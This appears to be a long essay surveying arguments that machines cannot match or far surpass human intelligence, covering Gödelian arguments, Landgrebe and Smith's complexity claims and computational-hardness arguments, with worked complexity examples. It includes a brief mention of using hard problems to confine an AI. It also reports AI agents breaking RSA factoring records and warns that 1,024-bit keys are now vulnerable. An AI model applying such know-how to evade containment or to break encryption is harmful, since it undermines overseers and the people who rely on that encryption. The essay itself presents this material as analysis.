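Paul Benacerraf had made a related objection in 1967. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he argued that we might not understand our own system well enough even to write down its Gödel statement. Lucas answered that other mathematicians and computers could help. But outside help changes the comparison, because Gödel's theorem limits what a system can prove from its own resources, and a machine that gets help can also learn things it couldn't have proved alone.

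People may also be inconsistent. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves its own Gödel statement and step 2 fails. Lucas replied that human contradictions are mistakes, which we withdraw when we notice them, and that someone who was an inconsistent system would be willing to assert anything. But he also noted that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common-sense ways of thinking, turned out to be inconsistent.

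Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, argued that Gödel's theorem applies to human thought only if people never make mistakes and reason solely by formal rules. Psychologists have evidence against both assumptions. In experiments that asked people to estimate magnitudes, a third of the participants were wrong by roughly 30,000%. We can trust the axioms of arithmetic without trusting every mathematician, just as the rules of chess guarantee that two pieces never share a square but don't guarantee that players never make mistakes.

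The same point applies to AI systems. A chatbot's chips follow their rules exactly, yet the chatbot makes false statements about arithmetic and later corrects some of them. Alan Turing made this point in 1947, when he told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*).

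Lucas thought that Gödel's theorem would still apply to a fallible machine that corrects itself. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) supports this by extending incompleteness to machines that may change their answers before settling on them. But it differs from Lucas about people, concluding that if the mind is computable, the plausible response is to accept an absolute limit on human reason.

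*Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) reports that Gödel himself concluded in 1951 that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas needs a reason to rule out unsolvable problems, and the theorem doesn't supply one. The logician Solomon Feferman found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but still said that the Gödelian argument did nothing to strengthen his view.

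A newer reply, *Provability of Consistency* (2026), argues that the sentence Gödel used to express a system's consistency says more than consistency requires. It concludes that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency under a definition that goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert, so machines never had the limitation Lucas described. The earlier objections to Lucas work even if that limitation is real. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), a survey, found that most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by arguments of this type, though they disagree about what is wrong with them.

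### Penrose's later argument

In his 1994 book *Shadows of the Mind*, Roger Penrose gave a version of the argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect a formal system and see that it is consistent. Penrose (1996) restated it in reply to his critics. In outline, each mathematician is supposed to reason as follows.

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof open to me. For short, "I am F".
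2. My methods of proof are sound, meaning that they prove only truths. So if I am F, then F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra assumption "I am F". If I am F, the assumption is true, so F′ is sound as well.
4. The Gödel statement of F′ is therefore true, and F′ can't prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that this statement is true, using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. Those are exactly what F′ contains.
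6. This is a contradiction. So I am not F, whatever system F may be.

Chalmers thought this much better than the earlier arguments but found a flaw in step 2, which relies on my being certain that I am sound. He showed that such certainty leads to a contradiction on its own. A reasoner who can do arithmetic and keep track of their own beliefs can work out that they would be inconsistent if they believed the sentence "I do not believe this sentence". So if they are consistent, they don't believe the sentence, and it is true. A reasoner who is certain of being consistent will therefore conclude that the sentence is true, and so believe it, which is a contradiction.

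Nothing in this reasoning assumes that the reasoner is a program. A mind with powers beyond any computer would reach the same contradiction that Penrose found, so the contradiction is not evidence against the mind being a program. Perhaps our reasoning is sound, but we can't be unassailably certain that it is.

Penrose answered that the argument needs certainty only about statements of the form "this computation never halts". Gödel statements can take that form but Chalmers's sentence can't, so the restriction avoids Chalmers's objection. Logicians have since tested whether the argument works under this restriction. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, Shapiro found that its premises are inconsistent if they use an unrestricted notion of truth. He also found that the usual restrictions on truth either make the reasoning invalid or require assumptions that an opponent can reject.

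In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) built a formal theory of truth and provability in which Gödel's either-or is a theorem, and judged two of Penrose's steps illegitimate. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends those two steps but still finds the argument partly inconclusive. According to *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, no consistent theory captures the argument in a straightforward way, but Penrose's broader strategy works in at least one theory.

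A special ability to recognise Gödel statements, if people have one, would also make little difference to most work. Engineers and physicists would hardly ever use it. Feferman noted that logicians have formalised most everyday mathematics in relatively weak systems, and that all the mathematics used in science seems to fit in a system no more doubtful than ordinary arithmetic.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

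Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a case that doesn't rely on Gödel. They set it out in their 2022 book and restate it in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, published in October 2026.

1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings. Complex systems in this sense evolve, stay out of equilibrium, depend on context and have no stable set of possible states.
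3. Existing mathematics gives only rough, incomplete models of complex systems, each useful for a narrow range of purposes.
4. So no program can reproduce the behaviour that such a system generates, including conversation and spontaneous adaptation to new situations.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that faster computers wouldn't help, because there is no adequate model to run. They don't claim that the mind is supernatural, and they call themselves strict materialists.

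Their formal support comes from ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. The exact definition is that its possible states can't be divided into two regions, each with a probability above zero, that the process never crosses between. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that the two averages then agree.

For example, a person who tosses a fair coin a million times will see about 50% heads, and so will a million people who each toss one once. But suppose everyone draws a coin from a bag and keeps it for life, and half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. This process is non-ergodic because the average over everyone is still 50%, but no individual will see 50% in the long run.

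Landgrebe and Smith's own example comes from *The ergodicity problem in economics*, a 2019 paper by Ole Peters. In each round of a game, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so average wealth across all players grows by 5% a round. But over many rounds, a player gets each multiplier about half the time. One round of each multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, or √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, so the player loses about 5% a round.

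Suppose everybody starts with £100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are £225, £90, £90 and £36. The average is £110.25, but three players in four have lost money. After 100 rounds the average is about £13,000 because a few very lucky players hold nearly all the money, while the typical player has 52 pence and only about one in seven is ahead.

### What non-ergodicity means for learning

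Machine learning adjusts a model to reduce its average error on past examples. The standard theory guarantees good performance on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so the future is never drawn from the same distribution as the past, and good test results guarantee nothing about later performance.

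The wealth game illustrates what "non-ergodic" means, but it isn't evidence that minds can't be modelled. It shows that advice to a single player would be ruinous if it were based on the average over all players. But the game is very easy to learn. Someone who records a thousand rounds will see that the only multipliers are 1.5 and 0.6, and will usually estimate their frequencies to within about three percentage points. That is enough to work out both averages and predict the fate of a typical player. The process is even ergodic if we record the logarithm of each round's growth instead of total wealth. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the simple example doesn't generalise to real complex systems.

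They also treat non-ergodicity as if it meant that the distribution changes, but the bag of coins is non-ergodic even though the odds of drawing each kind of coin never change. Twenty tosses are nearly always enough to tell which kind someone has, so some non-ergodic processes are easy to learn. Those that can't be learned must have some further property, such as rules that keep changing in ways that can't be predicted from the past.

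Models trained on the past often get worse when the world changes, but lacking a guarantee of success doesn't mean they must fail. People live in the same non-ergodic world and have no guarantee either. Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain can respond adequately to such a world without any preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They also hold that the brain is entirely physical, so they need to explain why no artificial system could have the same ability.

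### The reply from physics

One reply is that a brain is a physical system, and computers can simulate any physical system. The second claim is the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch put forward in 1985. It holds that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. This goes beyond the original Church-Turing thesis, which is only about step-by-step procedures. Deutsch showed that an ordinary Turing machine couldn't perfectly simulate quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he proposed a universal quantum computer.

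Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, the principle is a conjecture about physics, not a theorem. Second, even if it is true, simulating a brain would require its equations and initial state, covering roughly 10^26 interacting particles and the surroundings the brain continuously interacts with, and nobody can obtain these. Third, an exact simulation of one brain would only reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system. It wouldn't be a model that predicts an open environment.

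Their point about the initial state is good. A proof that computers could simulate a brain in principle wouldn't tell anyone how to build the simulation. But relying on this point changes the kind of impossibility they claim. They write that they don't think a complex system's behaviour is uncomputable once its equations are known. So they accept that some program might match a mind, but deny that anybody could ever find it.

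The answer about a single path is much weaker. A simulation that reproduced one path of a person's brain, connected to a simulated body or a robot, would talk, plan and solve problems as that person does. That person can't predict an open environment either, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

A builder may not need a description of every particle either. Evolution produced brains without measuring anything. It doesn't follow that a company could do the same in a reasonable time, and some sceptics argue that learning a human-like mind from data is intractable. But that argument is about the computation required, and it would leave open the possibility in principle that Landgrebe and Smith deny.

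### Copying a mind and matching it

William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, reviewed the first edition of the book in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He wrote that "cannot be modelled" might mean either that we know of no mathematical method for modelling complex systems or that there can't be one. The book claims that there can't be one, and cites the halting problem as an example of mathematical impossibility. Turing proved that no program solves the halting problem, but Rapaport found no comparable proof in the book.

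The book instead offers the judgement that a new method would have to be an even greater advance than calculus. It adds that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled out such a method. Rapaport answered that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either. He also noted that the specialists the book cites on complex systems disagree with its conclusion and describe such systems as algorithmic.

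Rapaport's more important objection is that a machine may not need a full model of the mind. He distinguishes emulation, doing something in the same way as the original, from simulation, producing the same results by any method. Two programs that alphabetise a list by different methods simulate each other, but neither emulates the other. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning to an argument that nobody can reach the moon because the only way up is a ladder and no ladder is long enough. That argument overlooks other ways to get there, such as a rocket.

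Landgrebe and Smith argue that intelligence requires the whole system because partial damage to the brain, or a drug that disturbs it, impairs the behaviour they have in mind. This shows that a human brain depends on its parts working together, but not that every intelligent system has to be built like one. Similarly, a bird can't fly with damaged feathers, but that doesn't mean aeroplanes need feathers.

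They also hold machines to a standard that people can't meet. The book says that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, and that this is unattainable where complex systems are involved. Rapaport replied that human drivers don't meet this standard either, and that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities without such proof.

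Rapaport argues that all thinking has to leave things out. A hot-air balloon pilot needs to know about heat and wind, and a description of every atom in the balloon would contain far more information but be worse than useless. If people act well enough on partial models of a complex world, a machine might do so too, and its partial models might be better than ours. So even if no one can fully model a mind, it doesn't follow that no machine can perform as well as one. A sceptic would also have to show that some human ability requires the full model. The book's examples include understanding a pun and recognising an urgent cry for help, but people sometimes fail at both. Rapaport adds that a machine that couldn't understand puns might still rule the world.

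### Benchmarks and unsolved problems

Landgrebe and Smith argue that the usual evidence of AI systems' abilities, scores on standard tests called benchmarks, is unreliable, though many people think these systems' results have already settled whether a program could match a human mind. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems in published software. The best systems scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting the results, because models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on SWE-bench Pro when it appeared. That test includes code that was never public, but its tasks were also longer and harder.

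OpenAI had also audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Landgrebe and Smith rightly count this against the benchmark, but not all of it supports their argument, because some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions and made models look worse than they were.

Their criticism of benchmarks is mostly fair. They write that it would be a mistake to think the failure of benchmarks proves their thesis, since a flawed test doesn't show that the ability it is meant to measure is absent. But they predict that if developers keep renewing tests with material held back from training, the results will show that machines can't cope with sequences absent from their training data.

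Unsolved mathematical problems come close to being such a test, because there is no known answer to leak. The most famous was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI system, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By the next day, several independent checks had confirmed it, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

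There are other cases like this. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published on LessWrong in early December 2026, djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which might take more patience than insight to find, made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

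Contamination can't explain these results. The training data did contain definitions, techniques and earlier partial results, but human mathematicians learn from those too. Alpöge also guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof doesn't show what the system could have done alone. The results are hard to reconcile with Feferman's 1995 view that proofs come from a combination of heuristic reasoning, insight and inspiration, and that machines can't share the understanding involved. Whether or not the new systems understand anything, they can now produce proofs that people had failed to find for more than a century.

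Landgrebe and Smith can still reply that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because its rules don't change and a proof is either right or wrong. Their central claim is about open-ended surroundings, where the situation keeps shifting and there may be no way to check an answer. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would be little evidence that a machine could handle a negotiation or a riot. But this reply doesn't rule out machines that surpass everyone at mathematics and at any other work with checkable answers, which may include much of programming and so much of the work of building better AI.

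## Arguments that the important problems are too hard to compute

Other sceptics accept that a machine could match a human mind, and even surpass everyone at mathematics or programming, but argue that the extra intelligence would make very little difference. In their view, the problems that matter get harder so quickly as they grow that every solver, human or machine, reaches its limit at about the same problem size.

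### Why hard problems might box in any mind

The travelling-salesman problem illustrates Walsh's point that exponential improvement in computers can't keep up with the running time of some algorithms. Suppose a delivery company's program tries every order of visiting a set of places. At 10^18 orders a second, 25 places take about six months and 26 take nearly 13 years, because the 26th place multiplies the work by 26. If computers double in speed every two years, the company must wait more than nine years before it can add that one place without a longer run. Walsh thought the rules of thumb AI uses instead also had fundamental limits, and that even a superhuman intelligence that accepted approximate solutions would fail at some kinds of problem.

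In Pebblebed's essay, Keith Adams finds these limits reassuring because they apply to every program that any mind could devise. His examples of hard problems are the travelling-salesman problem, satisfiability (SAT) and the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag with a weight limit can hold. He expects an AI to run into such problems everywhere, as people do, and to be constrained by them. Engineers could also use hard problems to confine an AI deliberately, much as cryptographers force anyone without the key to solve a hard problem before reading a message. All this assumes that P≠NP.

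Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, argues in Scientific American's *What the History of Math Can Teach Us* that people who can push back the boundary of what computers can solve need not fear a lack of work, "at least for now", because theorists have proved that some problems will always be hard or impossible for computers. He notes that computers ended the job of doing sums by hand, yet NASA now has far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it had human calculators in the 1960s.

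Myhrvold's argument has a gap that Adams's doesn't. The theorems apply to every step-by-step method, including any that a person follows with pencil and paper. A problem that no program can solve will keep people in work only if people can solve it or make more progress on it than programs do. NASA's history shows that people used to be better than machines at devising algorithms, but this is not a theorem and may not stay true. According to Intellectual Ventures' *IV CEO Nathan Myhrvold Shares AI Insights* (2025), Myhrvold still thought that human-level AI would take "three to five miracles", partly because AI systems couldn't create new abstract concepts and reason about them.

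### Gwern's eight steps

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, filled in the unstated parts of this family of arguments.

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve belong to hard complexity classes, such as the NP-hard problems. Examples are route planning, satisfiability, proving theorems, training neural networks and playing Go.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
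3. So the best agent will solve problems only slightly larger than the ones other agents can solve.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So if an AI becomes the best agent, its long-term consequences will be small.
7. If each AI has small consequences, all of them together do too.
8. So the arrival of intelligent AI agents will have only small long-term consequences.

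Gwern grants that the conclusion follows if every premise is true, but thinks each of the first five is questionable or false. Steps 4 to 8 are about what an advantage is worth. Steps 1 to 3 are about computation and can be tested against particular problems.

### Whether the important tasks are NP-hard

A proof of NP-hardness is about solving a general problem exactly for inputs of every size. People with a practical task can usually relax one of these conditions. Gwern lists seven ways around a worst-case bound, most of which don't require a mathematical breakthrough.

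An algorithm may only need to do well on typical inputs. To sort a million items, merge sort never needs more than about 19 million comparisons. Quicksort can need 500 billion on an unlucky input, but it averages about 25 million and is usually faster in practice because its steps suit the hardware. Programmers therefore often choose quicksort despite its worse worst case. They have to be careful when attackers can choose the input, since a worst-case input can overload a server.

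Programmers can also exploit what they know about the input. Any method that sorts a million items by comparing them provably needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are six-digit numbers, a program can deal them into ten piles by their last digit, stack the piles in order, and repeat with each of the other digits from right to left. This sorts the list in six passes, or six million placements. The limit doesn't apply because the program never compares two items.

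Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) uses finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another as an example of an NP-complete task. Nobody knows a general method much faster than trying every group of 300. But a program could discard everyone with fewer than 299 friends, and repeat this until everyone left has at least 299 friends among those remaining. Because Facebook limits each user to 5,000 friends, the program could then search one friend list at a time instead of considering groups drawn from the whole network. Some cases might still be hard. Fortnow notes that even if P≠NP, solvers and neural networks could work fine on the problems we care about.

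Another option is to accept slightly less than the best answer. Adams's knapsack problem is NP-hard, and 1,000 items have 2^1000 possible selections, but a program can get within 1% of the best value.

1. Leave out any item too heavy to fit on its own. Then round each remaining value down to a multiple of 1/100,000 of the most valuable item's value.
2. Rounding 1,000 items loses at most 1% of the top item's value. The best selection is worth at least as much as that item, so the loss is at most 1% of the best value.
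3. Every rounded value is now a whole number of units, from 0 to 100,000, so no selection is worth more than 100 million units.
4. Add the items one at a time, recording the lightest selection found so far for each possible total. This takes about 1,000 × 100 million, or 10^11, steps, which is a few minutes' work for a laptop.

It may also be possible to change the task. Some warehouse operators avoided the problem of giving robots human-like vision by having them follow barcodes on the floor. Gwern adds that machines can take on tasks that no person would attempt, such as guessing where a photograph was taken from its pixels alone.

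Some important tasks may still be hard, but a sceptic has to name the task and show that the cases people meet in practice are hard. This is straightforward in cryptography, where designers deliberately choose hard cases, but much less clear in engineering or business.

### Whether only small cases are feasible

Researchers have solved some large cases of NP-hard problems. Gwern notes that they have found exact solutions to the travelling-salesman problem for up to 85,900 places, a case in which the number of possible tours has about 386,500 digits. For a world map of 1,904,711 cities, researchers had found a tour by 2007 that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. On a 10,000-kilometre route, that is less than five extra kilometres.

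Proven guarantees are much weaker than this. In 1976 Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found a fast method whose tours are at most 50% longer than the shortest, provided that no detour is shorter than the direct route. Bill Gasarch, who writes Computational Complexity with Fortnow, recounts that in 2020 three researchers lowered the ratio from 1.5 by one part in 10^36. The tour of the world map is about a thousand times closer to the optimum than that guarantee requires.

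Satisfiability solvers have also handled very large problems. Gwern quotes a 2012 paper by Jussi Rintanen on a program that turns planning problems into lists of conditions on switches. To find one plan, the solver had to set 19.89 million switches to meet 70 million conditions, and it did so in 14.5 seconds without undoing a choice. The number of possible settings has about six million digits.

People tend to report the cases that worked, but solvers fail on some far smaller ones. For example, finding the 128-bit key of a modern cipher can be translated into a satisfiability problem. Only 128 switches are free to vary, since the rest follow from them, yet no solver makes progress. Solvers can easily handle some cases with 20 million switches, so size is a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends on whether the case has a structure that a solver can exploit, such as conditions that settle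 one switch after another.

Some NP-hard problems take far less time to solve than others, even in the worst case. One example is deciding whether a round trip can visit every junction exactly once in a road network where no roads cross. Known methods take time that grows roughly as 2^√n for n junctions. Ignoring constants, 6,400 junctions would take 2^80 steps, or 14 days at 10^18 steps a second. An exhaustive search over the settings of 80 switches would take the same number of steps. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) lists many NP-hard problems with different rates of growth. So for some problems with thousands of parts, finding an exact answer can be feasible even in the worst case.

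### Limits on good-enough answers

A sceptic can reply that approximation has limits too, as Walsh claimed. The best support for this is an AI system's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026.

Each equation in the conjecture fixes the difference between two unknowns. If every equation can hold at once, the problem is easy, because a value for one unknown determines its neighbours' values, then their neighbours' values, and so on. But if one equation in a hundred is faulty, a chain of 100 equations contains at least one fault about 63% of the time, and every value after a fault may be wrong. The theorem shows that if P≠NP, no feasible method does much better in the worst case.

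This matters for more familiar problems, and Max-Cut is the standard example. Suppose 1,000 pairs of colleagues quarrel, and a manager wants to divide the staff between two buildings to separate as many of the pairs as possible. Assigning each person by coin toss separates about half. Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a much better method in 1995.

1. Give each person an arrow that starts at the centre of a sphere with many dimensions. Turn the arrows so that quarrelling colleagues point in directions that are as nearly opposite as possible. A pair whose arrows are at an angle θ scores (1 − cos θ)/2, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are opposite. A computer can find an arrangement with essentially the highest total score in polynomial time.
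2. That score is at least the number of pairs that the best division separates. Any division corresponds to an arrangement in which every arrow points in one of two opposite directions, and its score is the number of separated pairs.
3. Cut the sphere in half through its centre at random, and send the people on each side to a different building. The cut separates a pair with probability θ/180°.
4. Compare this probability with the pair's score. At 90° both are 0.5, and at 180° both are 1. The probability is smallest relative to the score at about 134°, where they are 0.742 and 0.845, a ratio of about 0.878.

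On average, then, the method separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division. According to *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), researchers had previously proved NP-hardness only for ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941. The conjecture implies that any guarantee better than 0.878 is NP-hard. In a message that Aaronson posted, Dana Moshkovitz noted that OpenAI's papers also prove this directly for Max-Cut, without using the conjecture. So if P≠NP, no fast method can guarantee 88%, whether a person or an AI invents it. For the hardest staff lists, the best division separates about 845 of the 1,000 pairs, and finding one that separates noticeably more than 742 is NP-hard.

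This is also a worst-case result, and the method can do much better than its guarantee on small examples. Suppose five people sit in a ring and each quarrels with both neighbours. The best division separates four of the five quarrelling pairs. The arrows settle 144° apart, so each pair scores 0.905 and the total is 4.52. Every cut through the centre then separates exactly four pairs, so the method always finds a best division. It also proves that the division is the best, because no division can separate more than 4.52 pairs and the number separated must be whole. A theorem that nobody can guarantee 88% in advance therefore doesn't rule out reaching 100% on a particular list, or sometimes proving that the result is the best possible.

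The way the proof was found counts against the sceptics. Finding a formal proof of limited length is in general an NP-complete problem, and proving theorems is one of the hard tasks in step 1 of Gwern's list. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof since about 2009, and Gasarch wrote that in January 2026 he still expected one to take 10 to 20 years. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's model spent an average of about three hours of heavy computing on each problem. Moshkovitz has since studied the proof with Khot and others, and identified its main innovation as a new code, which writes a solution redundantly so that a checker can catch errors by reading only a few symbols. That looks like the kind of new abstract concept Myhrvold said AI couldn't create.

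Fortnow used to argue that if P equalled NP, computers could find the proof of any theorem whose formal proof was not too long. AI systems now find many such proofs, though no one has shown that P equals NP. He wrote in November that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of practical problems that would still need P = NP.

### Whether the best solver is only slightly ahead

Step 3 is right about exhaustive search, where a solver that is a billion billion times faster can handle only 60 more switches in the same time. But if a task takes n³ steps for a case of size n, the same speedup lets the solver handle cases a million times larger. Whether the faster solver is only slightly ahead depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the case, and step 3 assumes that it grows as quickly as in exhaustive search.

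The methods that get round worst-case bounds also support the sceptic's case, because once people have a nearly perfect answer, a cleverer solver can improve it only slightly. No solver can shorten the 2007 tour of the world map by more than 0.0474%. For Max-Cut, a perfect solver could separate at most 14% more pairs than the 1995 method does on average. If all important problems were like route planning, a superintelligence would do only slightly better than skilled people using existing methods.

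How much better than people a machine could be at a task depends on how far people fall short of the best feasible answer, and in some hard problems they fall far short. Deciding who wins from a position in Go, on a board of any size, may be harder than the problems in NP, and neither people nor machines play the game perfectly. Yet programs have beaten the best human players since 2016, and Gwern cites a 2021 estimate that human professionals lose about 1.2 percentage points of their chance of winning on a typical move. Myhrvold's article, which argues that computational hardness will keep people in work, also names chess and Go as the most impressive feats of AI. A sceptic needs evidence that people already perform near the best feasible level at the task in question, and can't infer that from the task's complexity class.

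Gwern adds that a powerful agent can simply obtain more computing power, whereas some sceptics, among them Naam, compare solvers whose resources are fixed.

### Presumed barriers that fell in 2026

A better algorithm can give one solver a much bigger lead than faster hardware does. Sceptics therefore often rely on the belief that no better algorithm exists, but several such beliefs turned out to be wrong in the autumn of 2026.

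The Fourier transform turns a sound recording into the strengths of the frequencies in it, and phones, scanners and broadcasters use it constantly. For n samples, the direct method takes about n² steps, and the fast Fourier transform, published in 1965, takes about n log n. For a billion samples, that is 10^18 steps against 30 billion. Nobody found a faster method for decades. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that Aaronson described as needing about n(log n)^0.9999999999999 steps, though he did not expect anyone to use it soon. According to Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026), OpenAI proved on 24 November that the best possible figure is about n√(log n) steps. That limit applies to methods in the standard model, which only add samples and multiply them by constants. For a billion samples, log n is about 30 and its square root about 5.5. So even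 if the constant factors omitted from these step counts were equal, a method that reached this limit would be only about five times faster than the 1965 method, which was itself 30 million times faster than the direct one.

The history of multiplying large numbers is similar. In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes only about n log n steps, and in 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found an algorithm that does it in that many. Gasarch thought the formula was neat enough to be the final answer, until OpenAI's model improved on it by a factor of a tiny power of log n.

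There was a larger improvement in matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computing in modern AI. The best known method for multiplying n-by-n grids of numbers took about n^2.371 steps until October, when OpenAI reduced this to n^2.25. A few weeks later, OpenAI proved that arithmetic circuits, which only add, subtract, multiply and divide, can't do better than n^2.25. Programs that manipulate individual binary digits might do better, though Gasarch thinks this is unlikely.

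Some of the advances are tiny. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n numbers add up to zero, and many researchers believed solving it takes about n² steps. An idea from an Anthropic model led to a method that takes n^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, this saves less than 2% of the steps, before counting overhead.

The largest presumed barrier to fall was the Exponential Time Hypothesis about 3-SAT. Hundreds of results about the difficulty of other problems depended on it. Brunner and colleagues showed that most of these results survive in a slightly weaker form if an older conjecture, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, is true. The conjecture implies that no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in as few as 2^(n^0.99) steps. For 1,000 switches, that is 2^933 steps, which is as far out of reach in practice as 2^1000.

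Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated how large a general 3-SAT problem must be before Anthropic's new method beats the best older ones. After several improvements to the method, the answer was about 2^(8.6 billion) switches, a number with 2.6 billion digits. Majdoddin also estimated that no algorithm built on the same plan could beat the older methods below about 2^6000 switches, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

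So far these results have undermined some of the sceptics' assumptions but haven't made any hard problem feasible. Fortnow expects practical SAT solvers to keep outperforming any version of the new 3-SAT methods. But the results show that decades of failure to find a faster algorithm are weaker evidence that none exists than many experts believed, especially now that machines are also used in the search.

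### Factoring, worked through

Factoring is a good test because people have strong reasons to do it, the amount of computation needed is predictable, and an opponent chooses the difficulty. In RSA encryption, the recipient publishes a number N that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read messages encrypted with it. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard. It isn't known to be NP-hard, and a large enough quantum computer could do it in polynomial time.

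Trying every possible divisor of an 829-bit number N could take about 10^125 divisions. The best methods look for two different squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N.

1. 41² = 1681, which leaves a remainder of 32. 43² = 1849, which leaves 200.
2. Neither remainder is a square, but 32 × 200 = 6400 = 80².
3. So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder. Since 41 × 43 = 1763, which leaves 114, so do 114² and 80².
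4. The difference 114² − 80² is therefore a multiple of 1649, and it equals (114 − 80) × (114 + 80) = 34 × 194.
5. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1649 is 17, and 1649 = 17 × 97.

The number field sieve, the fastest known method for large numbers on ordinary computers, applies the same idea in a more elaborate number system, where useful remainders are easier to find. Most of the work is a search that many machines can share without talking to one another. Its running time grows approximately as

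exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)),

where ln is the natural logarithm and 1.923 is the cube root of 64/9. For an 829-bit number, ln N is 574.6 and ln ln N is 6.354. The two powers are 8.314 and 3.430, so the exponent is 1.923 × 8.314 × 3.430 = 54.84. For 896 bits it is 56.74. The difference is 1.90, so the larger number costs e^1.90, or about 7 times as much.

| Length of N in bits | Exponent | Cost relative to 829 bits |
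|---|---|---|
| 829 | 54.84 | 1 |
| 862 | 55.79 | 2.6 |
| 896 | 56.74 | 7 |
| 1,024 | 60.14 | 200 |
| 2,048 | 81.02 | 230 billion |

These figures are rough because they ignore lower-order terms in the formula and the extra memory that larger numbers need. They imply that 2,048 bits takes about a billion times as much computation as 1,024 bits.

The public record for factoring an RSA challenge number had stood at 829 bits since 2020. PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026) reports that it was broken twice in September 2026. On 3 September Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition reached 862 bits with its AI agent, Devin. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used machines that were otherwise idle, but they discovered no new mathematics.

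Gwern expected constant factors and resources to matter in this way. The formula stayed the same, but better engineering and spare hardware raised the record by 67 bits in about two weeks. By the formula, a thousand times the computing used for the 829-bit record would be enough for about 1,090 bits, whereas the same increase would add only ten switches to an exhaustive search. Weis said that 1,024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors. That is plausible, since 1,024 bits takes only about 30 times as much computing as 896.

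The sceptic can point to the bottom row of the table. Doubling a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes decryption about eight times slower for its owner, using ordinary multiplication, but means an attacker needs about a billion times more computation to factor it. An attacker whose computing power doubled every year would need 30 years to catch up. People who can choose the size of the problem can therefore put it back out of reach with relatively little extra computation, and intelligence that only improves the engineering will not change that.

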